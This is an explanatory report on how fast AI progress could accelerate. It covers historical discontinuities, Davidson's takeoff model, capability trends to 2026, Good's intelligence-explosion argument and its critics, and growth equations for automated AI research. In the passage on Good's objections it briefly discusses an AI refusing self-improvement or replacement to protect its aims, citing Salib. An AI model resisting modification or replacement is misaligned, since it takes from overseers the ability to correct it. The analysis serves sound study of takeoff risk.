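AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in other technologies to see how common they are. Its researchers collected inventions that seemed sudden, partly by offering the public $50 to $500 for examples, as Discover reported. For each one, they chose a measure, such as the weight of cotton a person could gin in a day, and calculated how far ahead of the past trend the advance came.

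A study of 38 trends found 88 sudden jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, 39 of them equal to more than a century. Most were in trends too unclear to extrapolate with confidence. Only ten events clearly broke with the earlier trend by more than a century.

Four of the ten discontinuities described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) were records for crossing the Atlantic, set by two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, but their speed could not count towards an Atlantic record until one had the range to cross. The first to cross non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once. Similarly, a missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel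 extremely fast to cross at all. Grace thinks that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump in the record.

Two others depended on new physics. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while the best earlier explosives were about twice as powerful. The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, needed a critical mass to work, and came from a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Between 1986 and 1987, a new family of superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, raised the highest working temperature from around 30 kelvin to over 90.

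The remaining four were unusually large or powerful things that someone decided to build: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. It was about 400 years early if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if that growth was already accelerating. The size of British warships suggests that it was accelerating.

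If employers cannot use an AI system until it can do an entire job, years of improvement in its separate skills may take effect all at once, when the weakest skill becomes good enough.

The study probably overstates how common jumps are, since AI Impacts chose technologies that seemed likely to have them. About 32% of its trends contained a large, clear jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counted 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies and guessed that a third would hold up under closer study. That would leave four in 50, or 8%, which is probably still too high, according to the post. Two of AI Impacts' trends were in AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years' progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet set a record in 2012, although it could be compared with only two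 earlier years of competition results.

AI also differs from bridges and ships in ways that could make jumps more likely. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that an automatic training process works out most of a neural network's design, so people understand the details less well and could miss something important. Computing power has also been growing exponentially, so the later someone discovers an insight that makes every chip more useful, the more chips it will apply to and the larger the jump will be.

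### How Davidson reached three years

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy mostly assumes that AI improves without jumps, but still predicts a short takeoff. It estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four tenfold increases, but he thought anything from one to eight such increases was plausible. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which implies about five tenfold increases. The relationship between brain size and IQ in people suggested only about two.

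The speed depends on how quickly three things grow: spending on the largest training run, the computation each dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency. Davidson expected that, without any help from AI, their combined growth would produce a tenfold increase about every two years, so four tenfold increases would take eight years. A more detailed simulation that included more of the bottlenecks gave 12 years.

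AI shortens this by doing part of the research. If it automates half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. In general, if people still do a share x of the tasks, progress is at least 1/x times as fast. Suppose x falls at a constant speed that would take it from 1 to 0 in one unit of time. Going from 0.8 (20% automated) to 0 would then take 0.8 units. If the speed is instead 1/x, it takes

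0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 units,

which is 2.5 times faster. That would cut 12 years to just under five, and the full model also gave about five.

Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. If strong AI is fairly easy to train, the gap cannot be very large, so the typical gap in the simulations was smaller than his best guess. The simulations also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. The median time from 20% to 100% fell to 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. Davidson then used his judgement to adjust for possible jumps and practical delays. He kept a median of three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

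Some of the model's inputs are now out of date. It assumes that investment rises sharply once the world "wakes up" to AI, which Davidson expected around 2034. Alexander thought this was far too late when he reviewed the report. Davidson put investment in AI software and hardware at tens of billions of dollars a year. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that these four companies alone planned to invest $725 billion that year, although not all of it is for AI.

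Davidson also assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, a deliberately slow rate. Cunningham and colleagues found that efficiency at predicting text rose 2.5-fold every year. That alone would cover 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson's simple calculation allowed the same amount for all three sources of growth combined, once companies could no longer increase the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run.

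Faster software progress would shorten the three years, as would strong AI being easier to train than Davidson assumed. When he lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms, the median time between the milestones fell to 1.7 years. The effect of the early rise in spending is less certain, because companies that have already increased their largest training runs have less room to do so during the takeoff. Nobody has established whether AI has already passed the 20% milestone. Alexander wrote that the forecast would worry him less if he were sure that AI could not already do 20% of jobs.

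### The record up to 2026

If AI progress had been jumping, there should be breaks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and in METR's time horizons.

| Model | Date | ECI | Time horizon at 50% success | Status of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 value |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours 34 minutes | January 2026 value; METR later cut recent values by up to 20% |
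| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours | Below METR's 16-hour limit |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | – | At least 16 hours | Lower bound; METR calls higher values unreliable |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – | – |

The ECI sped up once and has risen at a nearly constant rate since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's September 2026 analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024, and the best score rose at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. If 14 is the right trend, Astra reached its score less than two months ahead of it.

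AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is too high to be very useful for a technology moving this fast. A jump equal to ten years of progress at the current rate would be about 140 ECI points, more than three times the difference between GPT-4 and Astra. AI Impacts would not count a two-year jump as substantial, even though it would be 28 points, more than the difference between o1 and Astra. The rarity of historical ten-year jumps is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could make a smaller jump that would still matter a great deal.

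The time horizons are harder to interpret because METR has revised them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time for METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

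Whether a model looks early depends on which trend one uses. The horizon more than tripled in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was five to seven months early compared with the trend since 2019, depending on how much the correction lowers GPT-5's value. Compared with the trend since 2024, it was on time or slightly late.

An average can hide jumps in particular skills, such as the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and September 2026. But even that rise included an intermediate system, Claude Opus 5, which the ARC Prize Foundation scored at about 30% in July.

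Two of Christiano's predictions from 2021 have also held up fairly well. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would considerably speed up programming long before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He also expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars a year, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. The $725 billion planned for 2026 is short of that, but far above the roughly $110 billion a year that Christiano estimated in 2021 for research on AI and computer hardware.

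These results favour Christiano's account of how AI would approach human level, but they cannot rule out a later threshold. Yudkowsky had said that, whatever happened, people would be able to find earlier systems that in hindsight seemed to lead up to it. The economic part of Christiano's forecast is still untested. World output would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. Davidson's model put ordinary growth at about 3% a year, which would double output in 23 years.

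## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

I. J. Good gave an early version of the argument for an intelligence explosion in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The printed text, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is mostly about artificial neurons. Near the end, he imagined that someone built a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, and used it to design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

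Like Turing, Good believed in a critical size. He doubted that any artificial brain would be very useful until it was close to that size, so the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many extremely good ones.

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes Good's 1962 version of the argument, which has more steps. Engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much on one that matches a human baby, and then only slightly more on one that matches the baby Newton. They educate this last machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994. Both forecasts were wrong about when the first machine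 would arrive, but that doesn't show whether he was wrong about what it would do afterwards.

Good gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would be left far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

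The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), explains why the new machine should be better than its designer, and not just better than anything people could design. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it cannot be better than the best machine people can design. If it can design a better machine than any that people can design, it can design one better than itself.

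A weakness of this step is that Good compares the machine with any one person, but a large organisation with computers, libraries and decades of earlier research would design it. A machine could be a far better designer than each of a thousand engineers and still be worse than the thousand working together. Good's machine would have help too, since he assumed it would control a large computer and an expensive information retrieval system. Its owner could also run many copies, if there were enough hardware.

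Good answered two objections himself. One came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical but thought, without giving evidence, that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent.

Good (1962) had already raised the other objection, that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. He replied in 1965 that it could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. This partly answers Salib's argument that an AI would fear a more capable successor, because gradual improvement doesn't create a separate rival. But an AI that expected the improvements to change its aims would still have a reason to refuse them.

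### What Good left unstated

Good's definition supports only the step from the first machine to a better second one. For an explosion, the gains must also repeat from one machine to the next without shrinking too fast. The process must also not be held back for long by anything else, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory or run an experiment. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even the repetition is only implicit in Good's text.

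Good's argument also does not explain how strong AI would get from about human level to ultraintelligence. It starts with an ultraintelligent machine, which is already far better than any person at everything.

Chalmers fills this gap by dividing the argument into three stages. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise includes the condition that no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

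The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first system. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, since a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning does seem extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers doesn't find either of two possible objections very plausible: that human intelligence is close to a maximum, or that people's ability to create intelligence happens to stop at their own level.

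The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument with the repetition made explicit. Each system is significantly more intelligent than its creator, so it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any its creator could have made, and enough repetitions lead to AI++. Chalmers identifies the crucial assumption as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that the ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to intelligence.

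### When every machine is better than the last

The proportionality thesis could fail even if every machine designed a better one. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase in intelligence that yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this pattern with two others, all starting from a machine that scores 100 on an invented scale.

| Machines designed | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%... | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%... |
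|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 161 | 125 | 121 |
| 10 | 259 | 133 | 121 |
| 100 | About 1.4 million | 167 | 121 |
| Limit | None | None | About 121.4 |

If the gain halves each time, the scores never pass about 121.4, although every machine is better than the one before. Repeated improvement therefore doesn't prove an explosion will happen, and neither does the absence of a limit. When the gains are 10% divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the scores rise without limit, but a hundredfold improvement takes about 6 × 10^19 machines, compared with 49 at a steady 10%.

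Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only until AI systems reach AI++. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, a steady 10% gain per generation would get there in 49 generations, but someone still has to show that the gains would last that long.

The table does not include time. If each machine took half as long to design as the one before, a series with halving gains would approach its limit sooner, but the limit would be the same. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as logically independent of the intelligence explosion. He requires only that the steps after AI happen "within decades". To argue that they would be quick, he adds a separate premise that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than brains. His conclusion could therefore be true without an intelligence explosion in the sense of years of progress happening in months.

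### Chollet: intelligence depends on its setting

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC-AGI tests, argues against the idea that a mind can improve itself in isolation. He says that intelligence is always specialised for a body, an environment and a set of problems, and that most of what people call their intelligence is stored outside their brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. A human brain that grows up without human culture does not become a scientist. He argues that a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them, and points out that most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing exceptional.

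If he is right, Good's first premise overstates what a machine's intelligence can do. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, but how well anyone does it depends partly on the equipment and knowledge available. A machine twice as intelligent might design only slightly better machines until the rest of civilisation caught up.

But the brain still matters. A chimpanzee raised in a human household, with the same books and tools as a child, does not learn engineering. A strong AI would also have most of what Chollet says a mind needs, because its developer would give it access to existing research, software and computers. His argument is therefore weaker against an AI inside a large company than against an isolated machine.

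Chollet also argues that science already improves itself. Scientists make instruments, software and theories that help later scientists, much as Good's machines would help design their successors. Yet he judges that science makes roughly steady progress, even though the number of researchers and the money they spend have grown exponentially. Easy problems run out, larger fields are harder to coordinate, and students need more years to reach the frontier.

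Science is an example of a feedback loop without an explosion, but it differs from Good's loop because it has gained more researchers and better tools while human brains have stayed about the same. An AI would also be improving the equivalent of the researcher's brain, and its copies would not need decades of education. But Chollet's point about easy problems running out applies to any researcher, human or artificial.

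### Thorstad: the growth assumption

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI could come close to human level. But he doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above the human level. He considers this claim implausible from the start, so he asks for correspondingly strong evidence.

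Rapid growth often slows down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad thinks research slows for a reason that would also affect AI. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

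Thorstad also examines Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that a 10% increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that raised the next generation's ability by much more than 10%. His example was Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage over an average person let him design a computer, when the average person would design nothing important.

One example from the earliest days of computing is weak evidence of what would happen after many rounds of improvement, when the easy discoveries were gone. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Intelligence is therefore not the same as the ability to design intelligent machines. It also isn't clear that Turing's machines had any design ability to pass on.

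Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, in *Superintelligence*, makes the growth assumption easier to see:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, researchers could simplify the first brain emulation or give an AI more to read. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible and might come quickly at first, but sees no reason to think they would continue for long enough.

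Part of the dispute is about how to measure intelligence. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exentially while performance improved at best linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Ignoring draws, an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating rises linearly.

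Chalmers had noticed the same problem. If the argument for an explosion works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic version of the first. "Proportionate" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a measure. He suggests basing the argument on a specific ability that feeds back into itself, instead of on general intelligence. Programming would qualify if better programmers can create still better programmers. An explosion in programming would matter only to the extent that other abilities rose with it, and he thinks the ability to do science is more likely to rise than the ability to be happy.

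Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues for many orders of magnitude. He concedes that running out of easy ideas may not severely hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond existing knowledge. A burst that packed five years of AI progress into one year could end well before machines were a thousand times as intelligent as people. Ord argues that equations that go to infinity may still describe part of such a process well, as exponential equations describe the early growth of a population that later levels off.

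### Hanson: one system or a whole economy

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, their shared blog. Yudkowsky argued that one AI, perhaps built by a small team, could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, an outcome people later called "foom". Hanson thought that improvement comes from many small contributions, which companies and researchers across the economy make, sell and copy.

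To test his opponent's intuition, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps the best ones for itself and plans to use them to take over one industry after another. Hanson thought few investors would believe this plan would work, although it is much the same as that of a self-improving AI. He compared UberTool to the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart's team deliberately used its own computer tools to build better ones, and its ideas were very influential, but it never took over the computer industry.

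Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The tools helped people write and share their ideas, but human brains still did most of the difficult thinking, and the tools did not improve those brains. Suppose writing and sharing take up 20% of the time spent on a project. Tools that made these tasks instantaneous would speed up the project by only 25%. An AI that improved its own thinking would speed up the other 80% as well.

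The Center on Long-Term Risk essay quotes a later post in which Hanson argued that there is no single ability to learn that a project could improve. The project would have to become much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which he thought would be very hard for a small one. The essay also quotes Anders Sandberg, who adds that people need to specialise more as knowledge grows, so a group that wants to lead in every area has to be large.

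Developments since then partly support each of them. One training process now gives a language model hundreds of skills, from translation to programming, so a single project can improve many kinds of learning at once. But the leading projects are large companies that depend on other firms' chips and on text that millions of people wrote. No small team has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world with a secret insight.

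Small contributions can still add up quickly. A thousand design changes that each improved performance by 0.1% would go unnoticed individually, but together they would multiply performance by about 2.7. A company with enough copies of a strong AI could work on all of them at once, provided they did not have to be made in sequence. Hanson's objection therefore makes it less likely that one system would get far ahead of all the others, but AI progress as a whole could still accelerate. Good himself predicted "a great many" exceedingly good machines in 1958, rather than one far ahead of the others.

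### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky tried to analyze the disagreement more rigorously in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He says the key issue is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional thinking an AI gets back from a given amount that it reinvests. The AI reinvests by using its thinking to produce more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, each of which makes more thinking possible.

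He also explains why the slow, steady progress of science might be misleading. For most of history, people could use their discoveries to improve almost everything except their own brains. A society that doubles its number of scientists has to spend effort on coordination and loses some work to duplication, and none of the scientists thinks any better than before. On this view, the history of science shows the return on adding more minds of the same kind, which could be much lower than the return on improving the minds themselves.

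Computer chips are a possible exception to steady progress, since their performance grew exponentially for decades while the engineers' brains stayed the same. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that if computing speed doubles with every two years of engineers' work, and the engineers are AIs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. The calculation assumes that faster thinking is all it takes to produce faster chips, but engineers also have to build factories and wait for tests.

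The 2013 paper considers other evidence, including human evolution and the history of chess programs, but does not claim to settle how large the returns are. Yudkowsky proposed that both sides write down explicit curves for the return on each kind of investment, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. The paper answers anyone who thinks the slow progress of human science is enough to rule out an explosion, though it doesn't refute Hanson or Thorstad.

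Economists and AI researchers have since written many such equations, though most describe something slightly different from Good's idea. According to Ord, recent models often assume an AI that already does research as well as a person, and estimate how quickly it could reduce the computing power it needs. The same chips could then run more AI researchers, but none would be more intelligent than the first. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and thinks it may give a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. He thinks modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap.

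Good's argument describes one way AI progress could accelerate. A system that is better at designing AI can help build a successor that is better still. The argument does not establish whether a 10% improvement would lead to another 10% or only 5%. Researchers have to measure that, and they can now begin to because the systems of 2026 already do some of the work of designing their successors.

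## Diminishing returns and whether progress speeds up or fades

AI progress speeds up if each improvement increases the research workforce by a larger factor than it increases the work needed for the next improvement. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows down because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

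If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because every doubling then lasts two months.

### The growth equation

Economists express the same idea in an equation that Ord traces to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

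dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to do some steps in order. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

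(1/A) · dA/dt = E^λ / A^β.

With a fixed workforce and a β of 1, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles. This is a mathematical version of Thorstad's analogy of a pond that nobody restocks.

When people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Under full automation, better software adds to E directly. If AI systems need half as much computation to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. If the gains are in training efficiency instead, E is proportional to A only if the extra capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Replacing E with kA gives

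dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β),

where c is another constant, and the growth rate becomes c · A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. The same ratio is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from periods when people did all the work.

From here on, r means the ratio λ/β. Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ a lot elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3. The two are always equal when β is 1, so the difference isn't visible in examples that use that value.

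### One example that speeds up and one that fades

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The table compares their example with one in which λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, so r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

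| Doubling | r = 1.39: months it takes | r = 1.39: months since the start | r = 0.8: months it takes | r = 0.8: months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

In the first case, progress after about 17 months is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the second, nine doublings take more than six years. If r were exactly 1, they would take 40.5 months. A constant rate may seem unlikely to arise by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people could keep progress close to one by restraining it when it seemed too fast and removing the restraints when it seemed too slow.

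The λ of 1.40 in the first example is surprisingly high, because duplicated work should make λ less than 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, each doubling would take about 89% as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but λ has a large effect on how quickly.

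The first example also reaches infinity on paper after 19 months. Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the form of the equation as well as on r. If each AI researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, the equation would be dA/dt = kA log A. The growth rate would then rise forever, but A would never become infinite. Similarly, if A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that, and so on, growth would accelerate without heading for infinity. A few months of rising growth rates would not be enough to identify the right equation.

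Progress can be fast even while it is fading. Neither example includes the jump in pace when a very large number of AI researchers first start work. Eth and Davidson suppose that this jump cuts the doubling time to one month, with an r of 0.7. The next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this might be similar to a year of improvement in the leading AI systems today, including the gains from better and more expensive hardware. So even if a company stopped buying chips on the day it fully automated AI research, it could have another year of progress at roughly the current pace.

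### How researchers estimate r

Research has become harder in many fields. Chan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed substantially more research labour to maintain the same rate of progress. That is evidence that β is above zero, but r can still be above 1 if progress is fast enough compared with the growth in effort, as in computer hardware. Davidson estimated that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for every doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. He and Eth say these figures may be somewhat too high.

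Hardware progress did not become explosive despite an r of 5 or more, because people had to do most of the work of designing each new chip. The figures also count all spending, including equipment. Counting only labour would give a lower r, which is the relevant one if AI researchers multiply while the stock of chips stays the same.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of the research effort. Eth and Davidson do this for algorithms in general. Across many kinds of algorithm, the median gain in efficiency on large problems was 28% a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which implies an r of about 4. They advise particular caution about this result, since the number of programmers is a poor measure of how many people invent algorithms.

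*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) applies more careful statistical methods to five kinds of software. It warns that simply dividing growth rates overstates the returns, probably by a lot for chess.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data a system needs) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
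| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.8 | – |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1. The exception is chess, which has the best data. Only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, reduces these results to a single value of 1.25 for software, which hides how much they vary.

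Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the exercise in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. It is also the most relevant, since the first system to automate AI research will probably descend from today's language models. The history of AI software therefore makes acceleration somewhat more likely than fading, as long as r for an automated workforce resembles r for the human one.

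### What could bias the estimates

Computing power grew rapidly in the same years, and its effect is hard to separate from that of better software. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low. Some of the apparent return on researchers' ideas therefore depended on companies continuing to buy chips. If the number of chips stopped growing, r would be lower than the historical estimates. A shortage of computing power for experiments could reduce it further.

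Counting researchers is difficult too. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, but useful ideas also come from neighbouring fields. Suppose software quality doubles every nine months. If the number of authors doubles every twelve months, r is about 1.3. If authors in neighbouring fields also contributed and the combined group doubled only every 18 months, r would be 2. If the researchers who mattered worked at a few companies and their number doubled every eight months, r would be about 0.9. Leaving some researchers out doesn't change r if their number grew as fast as the number counted.

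Most estimates measure how much computation it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it takes to run one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model only two to four times as efficient to run. At the low end of that range, the r of 1.4 for computer vision would fall to 0.7. But a company can use the same gain to make its systems more capable, which may be more useful than extra copies.

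Estimates based on training also leave out later improvements to a model, such as fine-tuning, tools and better prompting. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which one such improvement often raised performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, though only in particular areas. They think r could be up to twice as high with these gains included, and perhaps double again because of new capabilities that efficiency figures miss, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would be fixed.

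These corrections are about as large as the estimates themselves, and they go in both directions. The equation may also fail in an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested it against growth of a few per cent a year, not against a workforce that multiplies a hundredfold in months.

### How far software could improve

Whatever r is now, it cannot stay above 1 forever, because a given set of chips limits how good software can get. For example, no amount of research will make a pocket calculator think as well as a human expert. When software reaches that limit, more research achieves nothing and r is zero, so r must fall below 1 before then. The growth equation leaves out this limit. Ord notes that the equation's diminishing returns slow progress but never stop it, so anyone who wants the model to have a ceiling has to add one.

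Ord gives several reasons why progress might stop well short of the best possible software. The best neural network could be much less capable than the best program of some other kind on the same chips. The available training data could lack the information needed for some skills. Or the AI that started the process might have limitations that its successors inherit. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels.

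Forethought estimates that training efficiency could improve by six to sixteen orders of magnitude after full automation. It starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. If the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, its training would have to become four orders of magnitude more efficient to match human learning. Both numbers are uncertain, so the improvement needed to match human learning could be between two and six orders of magnitude.

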